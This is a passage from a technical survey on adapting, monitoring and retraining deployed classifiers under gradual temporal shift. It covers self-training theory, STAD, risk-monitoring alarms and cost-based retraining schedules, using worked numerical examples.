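CLEAR-10 and CLEAR-100 contain dated photographs from Flickr. Gradient interpolation is an older method that gives the network the date and trains it to extrapolate a short time ahead. It was the best of these methods on the portraits but scored between five and 12 points lower than ordinary training on every other dataset, so success on the portraits alone is weak evidence for a method.

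The fairest comparison for TEA is with DiWA, which averages networks without using their dates. TEA gained 0.6 to 2.3 points over DiWA. The forecast accounts for at most this gain, part of which may come from the different way of training the experts. In tests by Cai, Song and colleagues, TEA did slightly worse than ordinary training on the portraits and on headlines with DistilBERT.

These results partly contradict those of Madaan and colleagues, who found that averaging past models made performance worse. They trained their models on one period at a time without returning to older data, while TEA starts with a network trained on all the data. A developer who has kept the old data can do the same as TEA.

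### Giving the model the date

A simpler option is to add the date to the inputs and let the model learn how its answers should depend on the date. On the eight industrial tables of the *TabReD* benchmark, Cai and Ye found that adding a raw timestamp lowered performance by 0.05% on average over three kinds of network, and splitting the date into year, month, day and so on lowered it by 0.39%.

Their time embedding instead turns the timestamp t into waves:

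sin(2πkt/T), cos(2πkt/T) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The date is encoded as waves with periods of a year, a month, a week and a day. These waves place 31 December and 1 January close together, whereas the raw month numbers, 12 and 1, are far apart. A small trainable layer combines the waves, and developers can add the standardised date itself to represent a long-term trend.

The method raised performance by 1.31% for a plain network, 0.30% for one that looks up similar past examples, and 0.01% for one that already transforms its numerical inputs in a similar way. The gains are modest, but it needs little compute and suits data with real cycles, such as delivery times or the weather.

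Using the waves relies on past cycles repeating. A fruit scale could learn that berries in June are usually strawberries, and would then tend to misclassify imported raspberries if the shop began selling them that month. Even so, future values of the waves stay within the range in the training data.

The trend term, however, moves outside the range seen in training. If the training data cover three years evenly, the standardised date runs from about −1.7 to 1.7, and one year later it has reached 2.9. The training data do not determine how the network should respond to dates beyond that range. It may continue an old trend that has ended, or respond in a way that never matched any trend. For hairstyles and phones, which change without a yearly cycle, the trend term is the only part of the embedding that could help, despite this risk.

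## Following gradual change step by step

Developers who extrapolate before release have to guess how the data will change. After release, they receive new inputs, though without labels. If this month's inputs differ only a little from last month's, last month's model will label most of them correctly. These predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, may be good enough to train a new model, which can then label next month's inputs. Training on pseudo-labels is called self-training, and gradual self-training repeats it for each period in order.

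### Two lids on a colour wheel

Suppose a model uses a shop's camera to distinguish two brands of yoghurt by the hue of the lid, measured as an angle on the colour wheel. In January, brand A's lids are at 0° (red) and brand B's at 180° (turquoise), and every lid is within 20° of its brand's hue. The model assigns each lid to the brand with the nearer average hue, so its boundaries are at 90° and 270°. Both brands then change their hue by 30° a month.

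In February, A's lids lie between 10° and 50° and B's between 190° and 230°. January's model still labels all of them correctly. The averages of these newly labelled lids are 30° and 210°, which moves the boundaries to 120° and 300° before March. After six such updates, in July, the model's averages are 180° for A and 0° for B, and it labels every lid correctly.

January's model would mislabel every lid in July, swapping "A" and "B". Self-training on the July lids alone would not help, because it would start from those swapped labels. The new averages would still be 0° for "A" and 180° for "B".

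The model can skip some months, but not many:

| Months between updates | Change in hue | Lids labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 100% |
| 2 | 60° | 100% |
| 3 | 90° | 50% |
| 4 | 120° | 0% |

The outermost lids of each brand start 70° from the boundary, so every label is correct as long as the change between updates is less than 70°.

July's lids have the same hues as January's, but all the labels have changed. This is a pure concept shift, which no method could detect from those two months' unlabelled lids alone. With the months in between, a method can follow the change, provided each brand's hue moved the short way. If the brands had swapped lid designs overnight in April, the camera would have recorded the same hues, and the model would have misclassified every lid from then on.

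### When small steps are safe

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a guarantee of this kind for linear classifiers with two classes. Besides a limit on how spread out the data are, it has three main conditions:

- In every period, some linear classifier separates most of the data with a margin of 1/R, where R is the largest allowed size of the weights. The best classifier may differ from period to period.
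- Within each class, one can turn one period's examples into the next period's by moving each of them a distance of at most ρ, which is smaller than 1/R.
- The proportions of the classes stay fixed.

The margin plays the part of the 70° in the yoghurt example. Kumar and colleagues measure mistakes with a loss that is 0 for an example on the right side of the boundary with the full margin and 1 for an example on the wrong side. If the first model has loss α_0 and each period supplies n unlabelled examples, the loss after T steps is at most

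β^(T+1) × (α_0 + a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n), with β = 2/(1 − ρR)

If the classes separate perfectly and unlabelled data are unlimited, the loss stays at zero however many steps there are. Without the intermediate periods, self-training can fail. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a model that starts with zero loss misclassifies every example two periods later, and self-training on only that last period changes nothing.

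The guarantee weakens quickly when the first model makes mistakes. Even for tiny steps, β is at least 2. If the first model has a loss of 0.1%, the bound after nine steps is at least 2^10 × 0.1% = 102%, which is uninformative. A better proof could not remove the exponential growth under these conditions, because Kumar and colleagues also found a sequence of distributions in which the loss can double every two steps until it reaches 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

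Errors need not build up if the classes have a more regular shape. Kumar and colleagues also studied two round Gaussian clouds that move gradually. The distance between their centres is always at least eight times the distance either centre moves in one step. If the first classifier is close to the best one, and unlabelled data are unlimited, each update gives the best possible classifier for that period. This result assumes that each update finds the best solution near the previous one, and they did not prove that self-training does this.

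### How many steps to take

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which the errors add up instead of multiplying. With ε_0 for the first model's loss and ε_T for the loss after T steps, it reads

ε_T ≤ ε_0 + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

O and Õ omit constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. Δ is the average distance between consecutive periods, so TΔ is the total length of the path. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) extends this kind of bound to graph data.

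The T/√n term comes from errors in estimating a new model at every step. Dividing the same images into ten times as many periods leaves a tenth as many in each, which makes this term about 32 times as large. Using fewer periods leaves more data for each update, but with too few the steps become too long. Wang, Li and Zhao saw this tradeoff in the school portraits when they labelled only those from 1905 to 1930 and tested on those from 2010 to 2013. As they increased the number of steps in between, the error first fell and then rose.

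Their bound limits the harm that pseudo-labels can do, but it does not show that self-training is better than leaving the model alone. It relies on a lemma that any fixed classifier's loss changes between two distributions by at most a multiple of the distance between them. Applied to the unadapted model, the lemma bounds the loss in the last period by ε_0 plus a multiple of the direct distance from the first period to the last, and that distance is never longer than the path TΔ. The evidence that self-training helps comes from Kumar and colleagues' theorem and from experiments.

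### Seventy years of portraits

Kumar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the 2,000 oldest portraits, from 1905 to 1935. The next 14,000, up to 1969, served as unlabelled intermediate data, and the 2,000 after that, up to 1973, as the target. At each step, they left out the 10% of images with the least confident predictions. They did the same with handwritten digits that turn gradually by up to 60 degrees. The accuracies on the last period were, in per cent:

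| Method | Portraits | Rotating digits |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 75.3 | 31.9 |
| Self-training on the last period only | 76.9 | 33.0 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 78.9 | 38.0 |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8 | 87.9 |

The last two methods used the same images, so the difference between their results comes from using the images in order. The difference is 4.9 points on the portraits and almost 50 on the digits, which change much more regularly.

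A model already fits the labels it produces, so training on them may change nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore turned each prediction into a definite label, however uncertain the prediction, and used regularisation, which discourages extreme solutions and helps keep the decision boundary away from the examples. In a second set of runs on the portraits, this gave 82.6% accuracy. Using the predicted probabilities as labels gave 80.1%, and leaving out the regularisation gave 76.5%, little better than no adaptation. Unlike in ordinary training, more data did not make regularisation less important. With 20,000 rotating digits, accuracy was 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without it.

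A shift can be gradual because each image changes a little at a time, or because the mix of images does. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested the second kind by mixing in a growing share of digits already turned by 55 to 60 degrees. Each step replaced only a twentieth of the digits, so it was small in total variation distance, but the replacements were fully turned from the start. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for self-training on the last period alone.

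This is a serious limitation for products. Hair can get a little longer every year, but a new phone design arrives complete and then gains market share. The mix of phones on sale changes slowly, even though the first touchscreen phone differs from keypad phones as much as later ones do. Adapting in small steps helps with such a change only if the model's features happen to place the new design near the old ones.

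### Newer methods for the same chain

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, make the move from one period to the next less abrupt. They train on both periods at once and minimise

(1 − ϱ) × loss on the older period + ϱ × loss on the newer period

while ϱ rises in steps from 0 to 1. The model also labels only one small batch at a time and learns from it before labelling the next, so most labels come from a model that has already adapted a little. They report leads of 11.2, 6.5, 0.94 and 4.3 points over the next best method on four datasets. If the figures follow the order in which they list the datasets, the portraits gained least, with 0.94 points.

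Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, present FlowGDA, which learns how representations from one period must move to match those of the next. It draws straight lines between representations from neighbouring periods and trains a network to predict the direction and speed of movement along them. The newer images have no labels, so a line may well connect a male student with a female one. To keep the classes apart, FlowGDA also moves the old, labelled examples towards the current period and penalises the model if the original last layer then misclassifies them.

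FlowGDA reached 87.6% on the portraits, compared with 82.6% for gradual self-training and 71.9% to 73.8% for three methods that adapt directly to the last period. Huang and colleagues argue that stepwise methods can accumulate errors, but FlowGDA also goes through the periods one by one, so the more important difference may be that it returns to true labels at every step. Huang and colleagues seem to have taken at least some of the other methods' scores from earlier papers, which makes small differences unreliable. The portraits are the only one of their four datasets in which the change comes from the passage of time.

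### STAD: a last layer that moves

Methods like these retrain most of a network for each period. STAD (state-space test-time adaptation), by Schirmer and colleagues, updates only the last layer, with every batch. It uses a state-space model, which describes hidden quantities that change over time and the noisy data they produce. The hidden quantities are the class prototypes, one vector w_{t,k} for each class k at time t, which also serve as the weights of the last layer. The data are the representations h_{t,n} that the frozen earlier layers compute for the images in the batch.

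The transition model describes how the prototypes move between batches. Each one moves independently and is likely to stay near its last position:

p(W_t | W_{t−1}) = Π_k p(w_{t,k} | w_{t−1,k})

The emission model describes how the images scatter around the prototypes. If π_{t,k} is the share of class k in the batch, then

p(H_t | W_t) = Π_n Σ_k π_{t,k} p(h_{t,n} | w_{t,k})

There are two versions. In the Gaussian version, each class has its own matrix that describes a regular drift, and the noise is Gaussian. It needs about D² numbers per class for representations of length D. That is manageable for the portraits, where D is 32, but for the 62 classes of satellite images, where D is 1,024, it would take about 65 million numbers. The spherical version scales all representations and prototypes to length 1, so that only their directions count, and uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart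 of the Gaussian on a sphere:

p(h | w) ∝ exp(κ w · h)

A larger concentration κ means less scatter. There is one concentration for the emission model, κ_e, and one for the transition model, κ_t.

The prototypes start as the last-layer weights of the source model. For each new batch, the spherical version does the following:

1. The frozen layers compute the representations h_n.
2. Each image is divided among the classes according to its closeness to the prototypes: λ_{n,k} = π_k exp(κ_e w_k · h_n) / Σ_j π_j exp(κ_e w_j · h_n).
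3. Each prototype turns to the direction of κ_t w_{t−1,k} + κ_e Σ_n λ_{n,k} h_n, a compromise between its last position and the images assigned to it.
4. The class share π_k becomes the average of λ_{n,k} over the batch.
5. Each image gets the label of the prototype with the largest w_k · h_n.

Steps 2 to 4 also cover the three previous batches. For each of these, the sum in step 3 also includes the prototype of the batch after it, so newer images can correct older estimates.

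This example uses κ_t = 1,000 and κ_e = 100, two of the values in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, and ignores a small correction for uncertainty. If ten images assigned to the phone class all point 20° away from the phone prototype, they have the same weight as its old position, so the prototype turns by 10°. A single such image would turn it by only 1.8°. This is why STAD can handle very small batches. With one image at a time, it still reached 84.3% on the portraits.

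The assignments in step 2 are effectively pseudo-labels. They split each image among the classes instead of giving it one definite label, but the split is usually lopsided. With κ_e = 100 and equal class shares, an image whose w · h is 0.05 larger for one class than for another counts as 148 times as likely to belong to the first class.

### What STAD's scores show

The accuracies were, in per cent:

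| Images | Unadapted | Spherical STAD | Gaussian STAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 81.30 | 85.50 | 86.22 |
| School portraits, sorted by class | 81.30 | 84.46 | 84.67 |
| Products | 56.59 | 56.67 | – |
| Products, sorted by class | 56.59 | 62.08 | – |
| Satellite images | 68.94 | 68.87 | – |
| Satellite images, sorted by class | 68.94 | 86.25 | – |
| CIFAR-10-C, rising severity | 73.46 | 76.99 | – |

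The portraits are the best evidence that STAD follows gradual change. Each batch contains one year of portraits, so each step of the transition model covers one year, and in some years of the 1980s STAD was about ten points better than the unadapted model. However, SHOT, which does not model change over time, reached 85.17% on the same portraits. Modelling drift therefore accounts for at most about one point of STAD's improvement, and the unadapted models varied far more than that between training runs.

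On the satellite images, STAD gained nothing from the change over time. It gained 17 points only when the images were sorted by class, so the gain came from the order of the classes, as with LAME. Each batch holds 64 images and the test data cover five years, so most steps of the transition model connect images from the same year. When one class fills several batches in a row, its estimated share rises, and even images whose class is uncertain pull its prototype towards them.

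To test the transition model, Schirmer and colleagues removed it, so that each batch had to form its prototypes without the earlier ones:

| Images | With transition model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| School portraits, spherical version | 85.50 | 61.03 |
| School portraits, Gaussian version | 86.22 | 57.79 |
| Satellite images, sorted by class | 86.25 | 68.87 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 76.99 | 73.57 |

Without the transition model, STAD did far worse on the portraits than the unadapted model, and not much better than guessing. One likely reason is that nothing ties each group of images to its class. With two classes, the groups could form around light and dark photographs instead of male and female students. The experiment shows that STAD depends on its memory of earlier prototypes, but not that the memory works by following a gradual trend, since any anchor near the right classes might prevent this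 collapse. Putting the years in random order would test this more directly, because most of the gain on the portraits should disappear if gradual change is what helps.

On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA, which updates the whole network, reached 88.23% accuracy, more than 11 points above STAD. Moving the prototypes, as STAD does, cannot restore features that the corruption has damaged. An operator who expects both corruption and gradual change might want to combine the two approaches. When Schirmer and colleagues combined STAD with new normalisation statistics, the spherical version's accuracy rose from 85.50% to 86.20% on the portraits but fell from 56.67% to 44.23% on the products.

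### Using the order of the classes

STAD's largest gain came from runs of the same class, and another method uses such patterns directly. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, learn a table A, in which A_{jk} is the probability that class k follows class j. They combine it with the model's prediction q_t for the current input:

p_t(k) ∝ q_t(k) Σ_j A_{jk} p_{t−1}(j)

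Suppose a wildlife camera has just photographed several deer, so the table lists a 90% chance that the next animal is a deer and a 10% chance that it is an elk. If the model then assigns a blurred photo 45% to deer and 55% to elk, combining the two sets of probabilities gives an 88% chance of deer.

On CIFAR-10.1 images arranged so that each had a 98% chance of being followed by another of its class, the method raised accuracy by an average of 6.35 points across five base methods. On randomly ordered images, accuracy fell by 0.15 points with a safeguard that switches the correction off when order does not help, and by 3.92 points without it. On heavily corrupted images, the method tended to reduce accuracy when the base model's accuracy was below about 48%. Because the method learns which class tends to come next and not how phones or students change, it can be used alongside a method that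 follows gradual change but cannot replace one.

### How following goes wrong

If a camera is out of service for several months, the next step may be too long to follow. In the yoghurt example, a three-month gap puts many lids near the boundary, so the number of uncertain predictions rises suddenly. After four months, the lids are closer to the wrong brand and fewer of them look uncertain, but their hues have shifted much more than in a normal month. After six months, there is no sign of the change. STAD does not protect against this because it does not use timestamps and treats even a five-year gap as one ordinary step.

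An operator who has kept the images from the gap can label them in order. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes methods that generate missing steps artificially, for example along the shortest path between two distributions. These methods depend on the data having followed that path. January's and July's lids have the same distribution, so the shortest path between them includes none of the changes that happened in between.

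**Sudden novelty.** A self-trained model must give every input one of its old labels. If it labels the first folding phones as tablets, it then trains on them as tablets. Such inputs may form a new cluster or lie far from every prototype, which an operator can see without labels. Leaving out uncertain images avoids some wrong labels, but it may also remove the examples that show what is new. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) retrained a filter for harmful prompts every week on its own labels. Over ten months of change, this cut the share of harmful prompts it missed from 4% to 0.3%, but they warn that the method fails for completely new kinds of input.

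**Concept shift.** After the switch to organic bananas, a self-trained model still gives them the old code, then trains on that wrong label and repeats the mistake. Its confidence stays high, and only new labels can reveal the error.

Self-training can reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose strawberries get paler every year and a model labels the palest ones as raspberries. The next model, trained on those labels, learns that pale berries are raspberries and mislabels more of the following year's strawberries, because more of them are pale. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, but these don't because they are consistent. Kumar and colleagues proved that self-training can double a model's loss even when the data do not change, so continuing to update a model while the data are stable carries a risk.

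Confidence is a poor warning sign here because it can rise while accuracy falls, and each new model will agree with the one before it. A better sign is a predicted class share that drifts away from an independent record. For example, the scale may report more and more raspberries while the shop's orders stay the same. Kim and colleagues reduce the danger in their method by filling their table from the model's original predictions, so the corrections cannot reinforce themselves. For self-training and STAD, the most reliable check is to compare the updated model with the source model on a small set of recent inputs with true labels, which shows whether the updates have lowered accuracy overall.

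## Monitoring a deployed classifier and deciding when to retrain

A model that adapts itself can go wrong without any outward sign, and a model left alone loses accuracy as the world changes. In both cases, someone has to notice the loss and decide whether a new model is worth its cost. How well they can do this depends mostly on the labels they receive after release:

| Labels | Example | What to monitor |
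|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A cashier confirms or corrects every code the scale suggests | The error rate |
| Late | A bank learns years later whether a borrower repaid | The error rate at the time of the prediction |
| A few | An expert labels 100 random images a month | The error rate on the sample, helped by unlabelled images |
| None | Nobody checks the images | The model's uncertainty |

The same tests work when labels arrive late, but if labels take a year, any alarm will come at least a year after the mistakes began. The labelled examples also need to be a random sample. If cashiers report only the mistakes they notice, the measured error rate will be too low.

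### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

A team without labels can still test whether the inputs have changed, but the result is a poor guide to accuracy. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset. Of the 428 input variables, 190 differed between the earlier and later halves at a significance level of 0.001, yet performance did not consistently fall. In a dataset this large, even tiny changes are statistically significant.

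In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give an example in which two classes form well-separated clusters and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The input distribution changes a lot, but a model that separated the clusters before the shift still does. A monitor that tracks only the inputs could therefore raise a false alarm. It could also miss a pure concept shift, which changes how labels depend on the inputs but leaves the input distribution the same.

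Another problem is that repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a team that runs it on fresh data every month for three years has an 84% chance of at least one.

### An alarm for lost accuracy

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed an alarm that avoids both problems. It uses labels to track the error rate directly, and its false-alarm guarantee holds for the whole period of use, however often the team checks.

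Let R_0 be the model's true error rate on data from before release, and R_k its error rate in period k after release. The running risk is the average since release:

R̄_t = (R_1 + … + R_t)/t

Nobody knows these rates exactly, so the method puts bounds on them. U is an upper bound on R_0, and L_t is a lower bound on R̄_t. The alarm sounds the first time that

L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase in error that the team will tolerate.

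The upper bound comes from n_0 labelled examples held out before release. A simple version is

U = observed error + √( ln(1/δ_S) / (2 n_0) )

which is too low with a probability of at most δ_S. With 1,000 examples and δ_S = 2.5%, the added margin is 4.3 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas also use tighter bounds, which took the margin to about 2.5 points in a simulation with 1,000 examples.

The lower bound is the observed average error since release minus a margin that shrinks as labels accumulate. The margin comes from a confidence sequence, which is wide enough to be valid at all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ_T. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for one sample size chosen in advance.

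If the running risk never exceeds R_0 + ε, the alarm can sound only if one of the two bounds is wrong. Therefore

P(the alarm ever sounds) ≤ δ_S + δ_T

The guarantee requires independent examples and a measure of error with a fixed range, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong. It holds under any kind of shift, including concept shift and continual change in the distribution.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Of three corruptions, only shifting and distorting the digit's position was consistently harmful, although it arguably troubles people least. Motion blur and added zigzag lines were visible but did not consistently trigger the alarm.

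### The delay caused by averaging

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that a real drop in performance is detected quickly. Gradual change is a hard case because the running risk includes all the months just after release, when the classifier still performed well.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% at release, which then rises by one point a month. The alarm level, U + ε, is 14%, and each month has equally many examples:

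| Month | Error that month | Average since release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 6 | 14% | 11.5% |
| 7 | 15% | 12% |
| 11 | 19% | 14% |
| 12 | 20% | 14.5% |

The monthly error passes 14% in month 7, but the average passes it only in month 12, when the monthly error is already 20%. If the alarm allows for sampling error by using a lower bound one point below the average, it goes off only in month 14.

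A long stable period lengthens the delay. If the error stays at 8% for two years and then rises by one percentage point a month, the average passes 14% only after another 24 months, when the monthly error is 32%.

One remedy is to average over only the last three months. This average passes 14% in month 8, but it is less precise. With 200 labels a month, its standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the twelve-month average. A team that tests each window separately also has to divide its total allowed false-alarm probability among the tests. A total of 5% over 36 monthly tests allows only 0.14% per test.

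Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy, starting a new test at every time step and acting on the first alarm from any of them. A test that starts in month 7 leaves the earlier, good months out of its average. However, this weakens the guarantee from a small chance of ever raising a false alarm to an average of at least 1/δ steps before one occurs. With monthly steps and δ = 1%, that is at least 100 months.

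*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a different method to harmful shifts. Its expected detection delay is shorter when the increase in error is larger. Gradual change starts with a very small increase, so any method that limits false alarms will take some time to detect it.

### Making a few labels go further

With only a few labels a month, the margins are wide and the alarm is slow. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, narrow the margins by having a second model label the remaining inputs. The few true labels then correct for that model's mistakes:

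estimated error = η A + (B − η C)

A is the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled inputs, measured against the second model's labels. B is the deployed model's error rate on the labelled sample, measured against the true labels, and C is its error rate on the same sample, measured against the second model's labels. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose A is 12%, B is 13%, C is 10% and η is 1. The second model underestimated the error on the labelled sample by three percentage points, so the estimate is 12 + (13 − 10) = 15%. However bad the second model is, the estimate is right on average and the false-alarm guarantee holds. A bad second model only makes the estimate less precise, and a smaller η reduces this effect.

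Zhang and colleagues suggest that the deployed model could provide the extra labels itself, but this cannot help estimate a plain error rate. The model's predictions always match its own labels, so A and C are both zero and only the ordinary sample average B remains.

### Alarms without labels

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) replace the unknown errors with the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to its chosen class. They count a prediction as suspect if its uncertainty is above a threshold, which they set using labelled data from before release so that suspect predictions match mistakes as well as possible.

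Some suspect predictions are right, so the method subtracts the share of such false suspicions in the old data:

running error ≥ (average share of suspect predictions since release) − (share of suspect but correct predictions before release)

The alarm sounds when a lower confidence bound on the right-hand side exceeds U + ε.

The inequality relies on one key assumption. Averaged over the time since release, the share of suspect but correct predictions must be no larger than the same share before release plus the average share of confident mistakes since release. This invented example shows when it fails, with all figures as percentages of all predictions:

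| | Before release | Harmless new backgrounds | Hesitant mistakes | Confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect but correct | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Suspect and wrong | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Confident and wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| True error | 8 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated minimum error | 6 | 18 | 18 | 6 |

With the new backgrounds, the model is less confident but makes no more mistakes than before. The assumption fails because 16 is more than 4 + 2, which may lead to a false alarm. The method works well if the model has low confidence on its new mistakes.

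In the last column, the model confidently labels folding phones as tablets. The assumption holds and the minimum of 6% is correct, but it is too far below the true error of 20% to trigger an alarm. Confident mistakes therefore cause missed alarms rather than false ones. The organic bananas that need a new code are another example.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested the method with a tolerance of five points and a total false-alarm probability of up to 20%, which is high for a costly decision. On ImageNet images with the strongest Gaussian noise, the alarm sounded within 25 batches of 32 images for every adaptation method tested. The method also detected the loss of accuracy on the later school portraits. On the satellite images, the error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance, and the alarm correctly did not sound. The satellite test therefore doesn't show whether the method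 would detect a slow loss of accuracy soon enough.

When noise increased in steps, the label-free alarm sounded only slightly later than one that used true labels. It cannot sound before the labelled alarm while its assumption holds, so it has the same delay from averaging. Treating uncertainty directly as an error rate worked much worse. This method missed the drop in performance on the portraits for every adaptation method, and it gave a false alarm on unchanged ImageNet images with CoTTA.

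The method also detected a collapse, which the researchers caused by running Tent with steps so large that the model soon put every image in one class. It was less reliable with adaptation methods that change only the last layer, such as T3A and STAD. With these, uncertainty no longer distinguished right predictions from wrong ones well, and the distance to the nearest class prototype was a better signal.

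An operator who does not adapt the model should be more careful, because the threshold then stays fixed, and under the strongest noise the assumption failed throughout the stream. Checking the assumption requires labels from the new data, so even a label-free alarm needs an occasional labelled sample.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate model to estimate errors. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, which needs no training data during monitoring and is designed to ignore harmless shifts.

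### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Dasari compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs, each limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The main data were artificial streams of 10,000 examples whose labelling rule changed halfway through, so they tested concept shift. Labels arrived immediately. One policy retrained at fixed intervals, and another retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold. A third used ADWIN, a detector that checks for a clear difference in error between older and newer parts of a window.

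For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the accuracies after the change began were, in per cent:

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The schedule had its largest lead over ADWIN under gradual change. The slow rise in error never produced the sharp contrast that triggers ADWIN, so ADWIN used only 30% of its available retrainings. The threshold policy retrained too readily and used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the change started.

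Scheduled retraining did better partly because the alarms were poorly set. Dasari set the threshold at 27%, when the normal error was 23.8%, and measured the error over 200 examples. With that sample size, the standard error is about three percentage points, so chance alone would often push the measured error over the threshold. A sequential test with a proper margin would have triggered fewer unnecessary retrainings, but the study did not include one. The gradual change also lasted only a tenth of the stream, so the results may not apply to changes that continue for years.

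Retraining also takes time. When retraining was scheduled every 500 steps but training and release took 520, every other retraining was skipped. An operator should make sure each new model is in use before the next one is due.

The policies hardly differed when the model also learned from every labelled example as it arrived. Accuracy on the artificial data was between 77.1% and 77.4%, with or without full retraining. This strongly supports continuous updates where labels arrive quickly, although Dasari tested only a linear model.

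Retraining only when an alarm detects a change can require much less training than retraining on a frequent schedule. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pairs of malware families. With a small neural network, average accuracy was 82.5% without retraining and 96.7% with a new model for every batch of samples. Retraining only when the share of unusual inputs changed gave 94.9% accuracy with about 65% fewer new models than retraining on every batch.

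That is a loss of 1.8 points with roughly a third of the training. This result is probably a best case, because the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data and chose the detector's settings based on their results. They also did not try a slower schedule with the same number of retrainings, which might have done as well.

### Retraining by expected cost

Neither a schedule nor an alarm takes account of what retraining costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, choose the retraining dates that minimise

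total cost = e N ( α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods )

where e is the cost of one mistake, N is the number of predictions per period, and α = c/(e N) is the cost c of one retraining relative to e N.

Suppose a new model for the fruit scale costs €2,000, including labels and checks. The scale makes 100,000 predictions a month, and each mistake costs ten cents. Then e N is €10,000 and α is 0.2. If the error rises by g each month after training, and every new model starts again from the same low error, the best interval is about

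n = √(2α/g) months

With g = 0.01, this gives an interval of 6.3 months. Retraining and the extra mistakes then cost about €683 a month with a six-month interval, compared with €867 for three months and €817 for twelve. If the recent data are harder for any model, retraining will not bring the error back to its original level, and a longer interval may be better.

Errors rarely rise this regularly, so Regol and colleagues forecast them. Their method, UPF, fits a simple regression to past entries of the drift matrix and predicts the missing ones, including the accuracy of models not yet trained. It retrains if retraining would lower a cautious estimate of the total cost, which the actual cost should exceed only 5% of the time.

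On data about electricity prices in New South Wales, the results were:

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Fixed interval chosen from past data | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |

ADWIN and the fixed interval led to one retraining on average, regardless of the retraining cost. UPF rightly almost never retrained when that cost was high, but it retrained less than half as often as it should have when the cost was low. UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets tested.

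For gradual change, a retraining schedule based on costs is a reasonable starting point, with a sequential alarm in case the loss comes faster than expected. Dasari proposes such a combination for future study but did not test it.

### Which data to keep

Old examples are still useful if their labels are still right. A taxi from 2012 still counts as a taxi, and old styles may return. Dropping such examples can harm a classifier even when the data have changed. On Dasari's loan data, a continuously updated model was 71.5% accurate without any full retraining and 70.2% accurate with scheduled retraining. Dasari explains that each retraining used a small set of recent examples and lost some of what the model had learned.

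Concept shift, by contrast, calls for correcting or dropping old examples, but only the ones it affects. After the switch to organic bananas, the shop should correct the code on its old banana pictures or drop them, and keep its pictures of other fruit. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models between slow trends, where the model should keep the structure that lasts across the years, and changed facts, where it should overwrite one belief and leave the rest alone.

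A team unsure how much history to keep can train one model on all the data, one on the last few years and one on the last year, then compare them on newer labelled examples. Those labels should not come from a model's own predictions, since self-training may have repeated its mistakes.

### Checks before release

The new model should beat the current one on recent labelled examples that neither was trained on. Testing both on the same examples makes small differences easier to detect. If the new model corrects 60 old mistakes among 1,000 examples and makes 40 new ones, its accuracy is two percentage points higher, with a standard error of about one point. If the team has already used these examples to choose between candidates, it needs a separate set for this comparison.

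The drift matrix's cells to the left of the diagonal show whether the new model has got worse at older kinds of input that still occur. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* summarises them as backward transfer. With R_{i,k} for the accuracy in period k of the model trained up to period i, and K periods in all, it is

(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k<K} (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k})

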